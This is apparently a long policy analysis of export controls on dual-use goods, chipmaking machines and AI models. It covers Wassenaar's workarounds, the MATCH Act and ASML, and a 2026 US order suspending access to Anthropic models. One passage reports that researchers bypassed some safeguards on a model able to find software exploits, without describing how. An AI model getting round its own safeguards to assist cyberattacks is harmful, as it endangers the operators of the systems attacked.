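Many of the recent changes loosened controls. When the EU put the regimes' latest decisions into law in November 2026, it raised the licensing threshold for one common type of industrial laser from 1 to 2 kilowatts, and for rechargeable battery cells from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram. Members can more easily agree to relax a control that no longer matters than to add one that would hurt a member at war. The Australia Group, to which Russia does not belong, tightened its control on DNA synthesizers in the same period.

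The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, Wassenaar's thirtieth anniversary year. Its members had announced no results by 5 December.

The United States has also become less active. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and "significantly curtailed staff-level engagement with foreign governments", according to SIPRI. This could do serious damage, because much of the bargaining takes place in working groups and private talks between the formal meetings. Russia can veto finished proposals, and without American experts fewer good proposals may be drafted in the first place.

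### Wassenaar minus one

If Russia blocks an entry from the shared list, the other 41 members can still write it into their own laws. American and EU officials discussed this idea in January 2024 under the name "Wassenaar minus one". CSIS lists a series of national controls that followed over the next nine months, mostly on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing).

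The controls have spread further, with additions by the EU (National Law Review, *EU export control list update*, 2026) and South Korea (Yulchon, *Korea’s Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items*, 2026).

| Date | Government | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | France | Quantum computers, advanced semiconductors |
| March 2024 | United Kingdom | Quantum computers, semiconductors, additive manufacturing |
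| June 2024 | Canada | Quantum computers, advanced semiconductors |
| July 2024 | Italy | Quantum technologies, semiconductors |
| September 2024 | United States | Quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, an advanced transistor design, additive manufacturing |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Advanced chipmaking equipment |
| September 2024 | Japan | Quantum computers, semiconductors, scanning electron microscopes |
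| October 2024 | Norway | "Critical goods and technologies" |
| November 2025 | European Union | Quantum computers, very powerful chips |
| September 2026 | South Korea | Advanced computing chips, chipmaking equipment |
| November 2026 | European Union | More data-centre chips, more chipmaking equipment |

South Korea's additions probably followed the parallel controls, at least in part. Yulchon, a law firm, attributes them to decisions of the four regimes, but the EU controls advanced chips through entries that the regimes have not agreed.

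On 6 September 2024 the US government gave other countries a reason to adopt export controls equivalent to its own. Its new rule included a licence exception, which lets American companies export certain emerging technologies without applying for a licence if the destination has such controls. By CSIS's count, Japan, Australia and nine European countries had adopted or announced them by late 2024. The exception covered 24 technologies, but not every country qualified for all of them.

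Suppose a country controls quantum computers but not chipmaking equipment. Its companies can buy American quantum computers without waiting for a licence, but American makers of chipmaking equipment must still apply for one to sell to them. If the country also controls chipmaking equipment, its companies can get that equipment faster.

In the two-supplier game, the exception rewards B for restricting sales. The United States gives up little by offering it, and unlike the exemptions for Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, it does not allow more technology into China. But faster American licences would hardly compensate a company that makes a large part of its sales in China, so the exception probably works best on governments that were already inclined to adopt the controls. If partners do not adopt them, CSIS expects that the US might fall back on unilateral measures such as the Foreign Direct Product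 Rule, which extends American controls to certain goods that foreign companies make with US technology.

### How the EU got round the veto

Separate national lists caused a problem inside the EU because goods move freely between member states. An exporter could send a machine from a country that controlled it to one that did not, and ship it out of the EU from there. EU law partly addresses this. The Commission publishes the member states' national lists, and each member state can then choose whether to require a licence for items on another's list, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains.

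Adding the items to the binding common EU list would close the gap. But the Commission can legally add only items that the member states have committed to control under a treaty or one of the regimes, and Russia was blocking any Wassenaar decision on the most important ones.

In its 2024 white paper, the Commission proposed relying on the member states' own commitments instead. The member states confirmed on 23 May 2025 that they accepted the additional controls, and the list that followed in November placed these in a new "500 series" of EU-only entries. They accepted a second set on 15 April 2026, which took effect on 20 November. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the Commission describes these as commitments that member states accepted "within the Wassenaar Arrangement", even though Wassenaar as a whole had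 not agreed them.

The entries are as detailed as anything Wassenaar produces. The 2025 list covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP), a measure of peak computing power, of at least 6,000. The 2026 list added less powerful data-centre chips, with a TPP of at least 1,600, if they also meet a second test:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's advanced logic in square millimetres ≥ 5.92

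A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 600 square millimetres has a density of 6.67, so it needs a licence. If the same performance is spread over 800 square millimetres, the density is 5 and the chip falls outside the entry. The density test partly solves the problem that defeated the old computer limits, which is that buyers can replace one large chip with many smaller ones.

Russia gained little in Europe from its veto. EU sanctions ban the sale to Russia of anything on the EU's common dual-use list, with some exceptions, so each item the EU added on its own also came under the sanctions.

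### A successor regime

Some specialists would go further and set up a permanent body without Russia. Wolf and Weinstein have called for a successor to CoCom, and Rogowsky has proposed a "Tech Control Alliance". CSIS reports support among experts for smaller groups modelled on the G7, with South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands as members. Two Swedish industry associations wanted the EU to create its own regime.

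A smaller body could decide faster and share intelligence more freely. It could also spare companies from following several versions of the same control, a burden that the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU said was especially heavy for smaller firms.

But many countries' laws rely on Wassenaar's lists, so closing the arrangement could leave gaps in controls that work. European governments also fear that a new regime would openly target China and invite retaliation. Wassenaar also reaches well beyond its members. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar controls without joining, and Molnár (2026), speaking as head of its secretariat, said in *General Debate Statement* that it holds regular talks with 45 partner countries.

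SIPRI sees the lack of support for alternative arrangements as a sign that the existing regimes still play a unique role. This is weak evidence by itself, since governments might avoid founding a new body out of caution or inertia even if it would work better. SIPRI argues more convincingly that Wassenaar gave governments a place to discuss the controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing before they became national and EU law, even though Wassenaar did not adopt them. That helps explain how so many countries could introduce similar controls within a few months of each other in 2024.

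By November 2026 at least 33 of Wassenaar's 42 members had adopted or announced some of the parallel controls: the 26 that belong to the EU, plus the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Norway, Japan, Australia and South Korea. Allies can evidently agree fairly quickly on what should need a licence when Russia has no say.

Governments have agreed much less about what happens after they adopt the lists. One government can still approve an export that another has refused, and the lists may diverge because any government can change its own version alone. The EU has already done so in its 2026 update, which kept quantum computers and some of their components on the list but removed the general control on the technology for developing and producing the computers.

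The workaround also depends on Wassenaar itself, because governments copied texts that their experts had already discussed at its meetings. American officials now reportedly find it harder to attend those meetings, so governments may have no shared draft to copy for the next technology they want to control.

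## Aligning allied controls on chips and chipmaking machines

Allied controls on chipmaking machines predate the parallel lists of 2024. The United States negotiated them directly with the few governments whose companies make the machines, mainly the Netherlands and Japan. The talks produced real controls, but so slowly that Chinese factories could stock up on machines first. By December 2026 the US Congress was close to giving allies a deadline.

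Lithography machines matter most. Only ASML makes the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. An older type uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and its best versions, immersion machines, pass the light through a layer of water to print finer lines. A factory without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips on an immersion machine by exposing each layer several times, but this technique, called multi-patterning, takes longer and spoils more chips.

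The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. A Chinese customer had already ordered one, and the machine contained too little American content for US law to stop the sale. Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister. American officials shared an intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece, presents the episode as a model for dealing with allies.

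### The 2023 understanding and the rush to buy

On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted China's purchases of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to help a Chinese factory produce advanced chips, even if none of the equipment was American. For logic chips, "advanced" meant the 16-nanometre generation or better. A US official told Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

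The Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the US controls in early 2023, but the three governments never published the agreement. The Dutch and Japanese governments then had to write their own rules, which took months.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | American controls take effect |
| March 2023 | The Netherlands and Japan announce their plans |
| July 2023 | Japan starts requiring licences for 23 types of equipment |
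| September 2023 | The Netherlands starts requiring licences for its newer immersion machines |
| October 2023 | The United States widens its controls on chips and equipment |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands extends its licences to older immersion machines |

Chinese firms used the time to buy chipmaking equipment. Their imports in June and July rose from $2.9 billion in 2022 to $5 billion in 2023. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a Financial Times analysis of customs data cited in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025). China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340 by one estimate.

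Some of this was probably ordinary growth, because China was also building many factories for older chips that the controls did not target. But the older immersion machines were worth stockpiling, since multi-patterning on them can produce chips that the controls were supposed to stop China from making.

When the Dutch rules changed in September 2024, ASML told its shareholders that licensing for two of these older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, would move from the US government to the Dutch one. In effect, the Dutch government took back a decision that the US government had been making for it. The United States must therefore already have been licensing some sales, so Just Security's description of the older machines as effectively unlicensed until then seems slightly too strong.

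The allied controls were also weaker than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, told the Senate in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese citizens could keep helping advanced Chinese factories. Neither country would single out Chinese companies or restrict supplies to China's own toolmakers. The US normally refused licences for controlled chips, while Japan reportedly did not plan to refuse licences by default.

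### What allied law allows

CSIS examined whether allies lacked the legal power to go further. It compared four types of control and found that allies could mostly match the United States on only one, the control list.

| Type of control | United States | Netherlands and Germany | Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| List-based: named items | Yes | Yes, through national lists | Yes |
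| End-user: named buyers | Yes, through its Entity List | Only through sanctions law | Yes, but narrower |
| End-use: unlisted items for a particular purpose | Yes, including advanced chipmaking | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses, possibly more under EU law | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| Services: help from citizens and companies | Yes, including advanced chipmaking | Weapons of mass destruction only | Weapons of mass destruction only, under export law |

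The Dutch used the list-based power in June 2023, under an article of the EU regulation that lets member states control extra items for public security. Japan relied on its 1949 foreign-exchange law. At the time, the EU could not order its members to control chip technology. Its 2025 and 2026 lists have partly closed that gap.

The other three types matter because a list covers only the items its drafters thought of. Under an end-use control, an ordinary pump needs a licence if the buyer will use it to make advanced chips. A service control covers an engineer's work tuning a machine that the factory already owns. Allied governments can already use both kinds of control to stop support for weapons of mass destruction. But the US government decided in October 2022 that supporting advanced chip production in China could amount to supporting such weapons, and its allies have not adopted that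 interpretation.

Some allies get similar results through other laws. South Korea has used a law on industrial secrets to stop companies from transferring technology to China, and Taiwan restricts its citizens and firms from supporting the Chinese chip industry. In June 2025, Taiwan also added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. A few months earlier, CSIS had reported that no ally had publicly listed Chinese AI or chip firms in this way.

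Most allies also cannot control their own technology once it is abroad. In 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chemicals that chipmakers need to South Korea. Japanese firms legally avoided the requirement by moving production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, where Japanese controls did not apply, and this defeated much of its purpose.

CSIS puts only part of the blame on missing legal powers. The Netherlands and Japan wrote their 2023 controls under existing laws and could legally have done so sooner. CSIS attributes their delay to a lack of political will, poor American diplomacy, or both.

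### How the Foreign Direct Product Rule works

The United States can claim authority over goods that have never been on its territory. Under one long-standing rule, a foreign product needs an American licence if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. The EUV machine of 2019 fell below that share. The Foreign Direct Product Rule instead depends on how a product was made.

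A South Korean company that wants to sell an etching machine to a chip factory in China, for example, would work through the rule roughly as follows.

1. It checks how the machine was produced. The rule can apply if the machine is the direct product of American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose main equipment is.
2. It checks the destination and the buyer. The rule has several versions, and each applies only to certain countries, companies or uses.
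3. If both conditions hold, the machine falls under US export law, and the company needs a licence from the Commerce Department as well as any Korean one.
4. It checks for an exemption. The US government can exempt countries with equivalent controls, in which case the company answers only to its own government.

A company that ignores the rule risks American penalties and the loss of American parts, software and customers. In 2020, the first Trump administration used the rule to cut Huawei off from the chips that Taiwan's TSMC made for it.

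In December 2024 the Biden administration extended the rule much further, to chipmaking equipment containing any American chip. It counted any chip made with American machines as American, which CSIS concludes covers effectively every chip on earth. Since every modern chipmaking machine needs chips to run, the US government could in principle claim jurisdiction over any such machine anywhere. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not South Korea.

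The exemption gives allies a reason to adopt matching rules. Taiwan has gone further by committing, in its trade agreement with the United States, to write an equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule into its own law, according to Just Security. The same article finds that American enforcement has been limited where allies do not help. Their help matters because the shipping records and the employees who know about a sale are usually in the exporter's country.

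### Sorting countries into tiers

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to set one worldwide system for selling AI chips. Its AI Diffusion Framework divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy essentially none. Every other country came in between, with a limit on how much computing power it could import. (The Framework also introduced a control on model weights.)

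For most countries in the middle tier the limit was 790 million units of total processing performance up to the end of 2027. Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for AI, rates 15,824 units:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000 chips

That is enough for one large data centre, but not for a national industry. Small orders did not count towards the limit, and companies that met American security requirements could apply to buy more.

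Chinese companies could buy restricted chips through third countries or rent them there, and the Framework's limit on each country's imports would have capped how many they could obtain this way. But the middle tier included close allies. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier. Germany was one of them, but Poland, a NATO member bound by the same EU control list, was in the middle tier, as were Portugal, Greece, Switzerland, Israel and Singapore.

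The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that every member state should be able to buy chips without limits. Poland's government also complained. The tiers made little sense inside a single market, where a company in Warsaw can ordinarily buy equipment from a supplier in Berlin.

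The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the Framework, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The administration then negotiated large chip sales country by country, beginning with the Gulf monarchies. This avoided publicly ranking countries, but left smaller allies with no published standard they could meet to be sure of supply.

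### The STRIDE and MATCH Acts

Congress has since taken up chipmaking machines in the STRIDE Act, which would leave the State Department to align allied controls through diplomacy. The bill extends that effort beyond finished machines to materials, components and design software. Just Security notes that American controls leave a significant gap in chemical inputs. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 44 to 0, according to LegiList's *STRIDE Act* (2025).

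The MATCH Act sets a deadline and a penalty for missing it. With limited exceptions, it would cut all of China off from "chokepoint" machines that Chinese companies cannot yet equal. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, lists at least two kinds: DUV immersion lithography and cryogenic etching, which carves very deep, narrow holes in chilled wafers. The bill would also block a much wider range of equipment from going to any factory run by five Chinese companies: Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

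The two chambers wrote different versions. The table compares the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which the House committee considered in April.

| | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies to adopt matching controls | 150 days after the bill becomes law | 240 days |
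| One possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Servicing machines at covered factories | Needs a licence, with a policy of refusal | Needs a licence |
| What triggers American control of an ally's exports | Officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that delay would harm US security | Officials cannot certify that every allied supplier has matched |

The House bill also began with 150 days, but the committee lengthened the period. An ally could have at most 240 days under the Senate bill and 300 under the House committee's text. The Dutch took about 11 months from the American controls of October 2022 to introduce their first licence requirement, and almost two years to cover the older machines, so even 300 days would be quicker than the Dutch response.

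If an ally misses the deadline, the Commerce Department must control that country's machines itself. It could do so directly, by treating any machine that contains American content or American-designed chips as subject to US law, or indirectly, by attaching conditions to American components. The components that officials must consider under the House text include deep ultraviolet light sources, which ASML gets from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego. The department would write to the heads of the foreign companies to explain their new obligations and the penalties.

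An ally could end American controls by adopting equivalent rules. But if it later weakened them or started granting more licences, the US government would have to reimpose its own controls within 60 days. Wassenaar has no such check on its members' licensing. Under the provision, American officials would also judge how a Dutch minister uses a power under Dutch law.

The Senate bill exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC would benefit, so South Korea and Taiwan have less reason to oppose the bill than the Netherlands does.

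### Into the defence bill

The House committee approved MATCH by 36 votes to 8 in April 2026. Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 12 November the Republican chairmen of three House committees jointly called for its inclusion (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). A scandal at Nvidia that month added momentum by raising doubts about how carefully the company kept its chips out of China.

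On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include MATCH in the final text, which removed the last obstacle inside Congress. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that a late concession lets companies maintain restricted machines already in China if they have American permission. Earlier terms would have barred such maintenance. The effect of the concession depends on how many licences the Commerce Department grants, since routine refusals would amount to a ban.

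By 5 December neither chamber had voted on the final bill. A vote was likely around the middle of the month.

### The Dutch campaign

Dutch ministers had been lobbying against the bill for months, and by late June they had travelled to Washington twice (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the government publicly called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that he aimed to stop MATCH from passing. The next day the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).

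Šefčovič, now the EU's trade commissioner, said on 30 November that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". In Paris two days later, President Macron called for solidarity with any member state under economic pressure, and the French trade minister said that all the EU's instruments remained available. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that relays Reuters and Bloomberg, reported the two French statements in *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*. The strongest of those instruments is probably the EU's 2023 anti-coercion law, which allows it to retaliate with tariffs and limits on market access.

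The campaign may have started too late. European governments had assumed for months that President Trump's relaxed attitude to chip exports would keep the bill from passing. When they appealed to the White House, officials replied that the bill was Congress's idea. Pete Ricketts, its main sponsor in the Senate, ruled out changes to protect European industry (Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*).

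The servicing concession did not satisfy the Dutch. On 4 December Sjoerdsma confirmed that the government still wanted to stop the bill and would look for ways to resist its application if it passed (tradingcenter.it's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*). The cabinet wrote to Congress the same day, following a letter from parliament. American companies also need ASML's machines, but Prime Minister Rob Jetten would not say whether his government might use the company's position as leverage. He said only that the Netherlands had to be ready for anything (Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*). He planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December.

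#### ASML's exposure

China provided 29.1% of ASML's net sales in 2025. Reports of 33% for that year probably count only machine sales. The company expects about 20% for 2026, and the share was 19% in the first nine months. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion of sales is at risk.

Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, has warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14–15%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). That seems too large to be lost servicing income alone. Services bring in about 25% of ASML's revenue worldwide, so if China's share of that matched its share of total sales in 2025, Chinese servicing would bring in about 7% of the company's revenue. The larger figure may include lost sales of new machines that customers would not buy without a maintenance contract.

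The loss would be serious but survivable for a company whose other customers are expanding quickly. In the two-supplier game, restricting now costs the Netherlands less than it did in 2024, when China was buying 40% of ASML's machines. Yet Dutch opposition has grown, which suggests the government cares about who decides on the controls as well as the money.

#### Washington's own sales

Sjoerdsma has also complained that the United States lets very advanced AI chips go to China while demanding more restraint from its allies, according to the investor article *ASML Aktie* (2026). In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from selling the H20, a chip it had weakened for the Chinese market. In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the far more powerful H200, with 25% going to the government.

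The complaint has merit, because a Dutch minister who has to justify lost sales on security grounds can point to an American government that earned money from similar sales. Those American sales also add to the doubts about Washington's own commitment that Park warned of.

American policy has since moved closer to what Washington asks of others. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China and tells investors to expect no revenue there. It still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. The defence bill would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If both bills pass, American and Dutch companies would at least lose Chinese customers under the same law.

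#### China's counter-rules

ASML also has to obey Chinese law in China, including the April 2026 regulations against improper foreign jurisdiction. If the US government refused ASML a licence to repair a machine at SMIC, and China ordered the company to honour its service contract, ASML would have to break one country's law.

China also passed at least five laws on economic security between 2020 and early 2025, by CSIS's count. Its October 2024 export-control rules include an equivalent of the American Entity List. It can apply its controls to specific countries and to goods abroad, which most American allies cannot do.

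Sjoerdsma has seen no sign that Beijing plans to retaliate against the Netherlands over MATCH, because Chinese officials regard it as an American matter. That may result from the Dutch campaign. If the Netherlands adopted the same controls voluntarily, China would have more reason to hold it responsible.

#### Would compulsion work?

The bill's supporters can reasonably reply to the Dutch that voluntary alignment took two years, which let Chinese factories stock up on machines, and that American toolmakers have faced stricter rules than their foreign competitors throughout. The Senate bill calls a diplomatic agreement the best and most sustainable route, and would use compulsion only after the deadline.

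Amuse on X objects that the deadline would weaken American negotiators. Current law directs the president to seek matching allied controls "to the extent possible", so negotiators can accept a partial match in exchange for something else. MATCH would replace this with a test of equal effect that Congress sets in advance. The House text also forbids officials to use the extension to accept anything less.

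Enforcement is the larger difficulty. The United States could withhold light sources from ASML, but without them ASML could not build DUV machines for American or Taiwanese chipmakers either. Fines are a more believable threat, but European governments might respond by ordering ASML to ignore American law, as they did with their pipeline companies in 1982. ASML would probably comply with the US anyway, because it depends on American parts and customers, so MATCH could well stop the sales it targets. But the Dutch government might later become less willing to share information or to adopt the next control.

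### What the controls have achieved

Chinese companies still make advanced chips on older machines. SMIC used multi-patterning to produce a 7-nanometre chip for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, and now makes AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950. CXMT began mass-producing a fifth generation of memory chips in September 2026, also without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, according to VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung "đòn chí mạng"*.

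Making chips this way is expensive. Industry insiders estimate that only about 40% of the chips on a wafer work when SMIC does this, compared with the usual 80%. At half the usual yield, a factory needs twice as many wafers to produce the same number of working chips, and each wafer spends longer in the machines. David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have.

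Low yields limit the supply of Chinese AI chips, but Chinese developers have built strong models. DeepSeek trained its R1 model, which startled investors in January 2025, on Nvidia H800 chips that the United States did not restrict until October 2023. R1 is therefore evidence both that the first controls had a loophole and that skilled engineers can do a lot with limited hardware. Chip controls may limit how many models China can run, and for how many users, more than they limit the quality of its best model.

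ASML's Dassen and the Dutch government argue that tighter controls would speed up Chinese toolmaking. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The timing of that rise is consistent with the argument, as is the surge in patents that Liu and colleagues found after export controls. But China was subsidising its toolmakers years before the US controls of October 2022, and would have wanted its own suppliers anyway. ASML also has an obvious interest in making the argument.

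Chinese toolmakers have made the least progress in lithography. VietTimes puts domestic production of DUV machines at about five a year, compared with the 343 that China had imported from ASML by early 2026. The number of machines in Chinese factories grew by more than 170 in roughly two years, or about 85 a year. If demand stayed at that level and ASML stopped selling to China, the country would go without about 94% of the machines it needed, or (85 − 5) ÷ 85, assuming it found no other supplier and its own machines were as good as ASML's.

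That figure would fall as Chinese production grew. CXMT and YMTC have also reportedly stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would hurt them much less in 2027 than it would have in 2023.

A ban would also affect chips that have little to do with AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it could not expand that production without new DUV machines. Older memory chips, already scarce and expensive, are made with the same kind of equipment.

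Servicing gives the allies leverage over machines that China already has. IO+ reports that output at Chinese factories would start to deteriorate within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, and multi-patterning wears the machines out faster. But Lithos Graphein, the pseudonym of a lithography veteran, expects that after a complete withdrawal, the Chinese company Shanghai Aishengna would hire ASML's local engineers, take the machines apart and learn from their data. By allowing some servicing under licence, the December compromise could keep ASML's engineers in those factories. The US government could then cut off the most worrying factories without letting a competitor take over servicing for all of ASML's machines in China.

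## Export controls on AI models and on foreign access to them

Controls on chipmaking machines work partly because someone has to ship, install and maintain each machine, but an AI model needs none of this. The United States has tried twice to control models directly. It dropped a January 2025 rule on model weights before companies had to comply. In June 2026 it issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for everyone, one for two weeks and the other for nearly three.

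The United States also needs its allies less to control AI models than to control machines, because none of them makes a model as strong as the best American ones. Allied governments therefore have little say over these controls, although the June order covered their citizens too.

### How a model crosses a border

Model weights can leave the country as a copied file, but most foreign customers of closed models use them through a hosted service. When a bank in Toronto queries a model on a server in the United States, no product in the usual sense crosses the border.

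A foreign developer can also learn from a strong model's answers. In distillation, the developer asks the model a very large number of questions and trains a weaker model on the replies. The copy is imperfect, but the developer avoids much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers.

Export law is best suited to controlling copies of a model's files. In three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the US Commerce Department said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), companies still rely on those opinions. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote use, but it has not become law.

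### The 2025 control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Framework, better known for its limits on chips, also created a control-list entry for model weights. The entry covered models trained with more than about 10^26 operations, according to the Japanese company Timewell. An H100 chip performs up to 989 trillion operations a second. If it averages 40% of that speed, the threshold works out as:

10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

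That is about 29,000 chips running for 100 days, which only a few companies could afford.

The rule exempted open-weight models, because American export controls generally do not apply to published information. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since there was little point in restricting a model when anyone could download a better one. The control would therefore have covered fewer models as open ones improved.

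Companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries could receive controlled weights without a licence, while companies elsewhere generally needed one. Hosted use remained unrestricted, so a Polish bank that needed a licence to hold the weights could still send questions to the model.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, along with the chip limits. Mayer Brown describes this as a policy of non-enforcement, while Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded. Either way, the government was not applying any published control on model weights when it decided to act against Anthropic.

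### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. In April 2026 the company gave an early version, Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations so they could repair their own systems. On 9 June it publicly released Fable 5, a version of the newer Mythos 5 with added safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of those safeguards, and the government learned of it. The two sides disagree about how serious the weakness was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the weakness could make Fable usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive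 to suspend access* (2026) that the weakness was narrow and exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence, without publishing a rule or asking for public comment. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. This applied to people abroad, to those in the United States without permanent residence, and to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

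Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing that explicitly ruled out mandatory licences, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) points out. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the June letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

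Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. Named organisations could use Mythos 5 again, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but Fable remained unavailable. On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes OpenAI as hoping that such requests would not become the long-term default.

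Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to DW. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Anthropic also added a safeguard that blocks the behaviour Amazon had found and sends the blocked requests to an older model, Hindustan Times reports. Fable returned on 1 July.

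### Whether using a model is an export

American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, an engineer in Texas who shows a Canadian colleague the controlled design of a missile guidance system has exported it to Canada.

The department treated letting a foreigner use a model as the same kind of act. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this a considerable stretch, because a user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The department itself said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not the same as releasing it.

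The deemed-export rules leave out object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The government could reply that distillation lets users extract much of what a model can do, but that looks similar to reconstructing source code from object code.

The order's reach is also hard to justify. The letter cited a provision on military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but required a licence for every foreigner. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented. The letter also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. That power fits a new kind of model better, but it does not settle whether using a model counts as an export.

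Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to a model's weights. But an order limited to the weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff rather than ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Those staff may have included people needed to fix the safeguards.

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive because, if officials believed that foreigners could unlock dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the facts later. This is a good defence of acting fast, but it does not explain why the order covered British and Canadian users when the 2025 rule had shown that the department could exempt close allies.

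Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the legal question may stay open until the department sends another such letter.

### How allied governments reacted

G7 leaders met at Evian, France, three days after the order. President Macron welcomed American recognition that frontier models can be dangerous, but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He warned that nobody would buy American AI if it could be shut off at any moment. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was never a good idea to have only one option.

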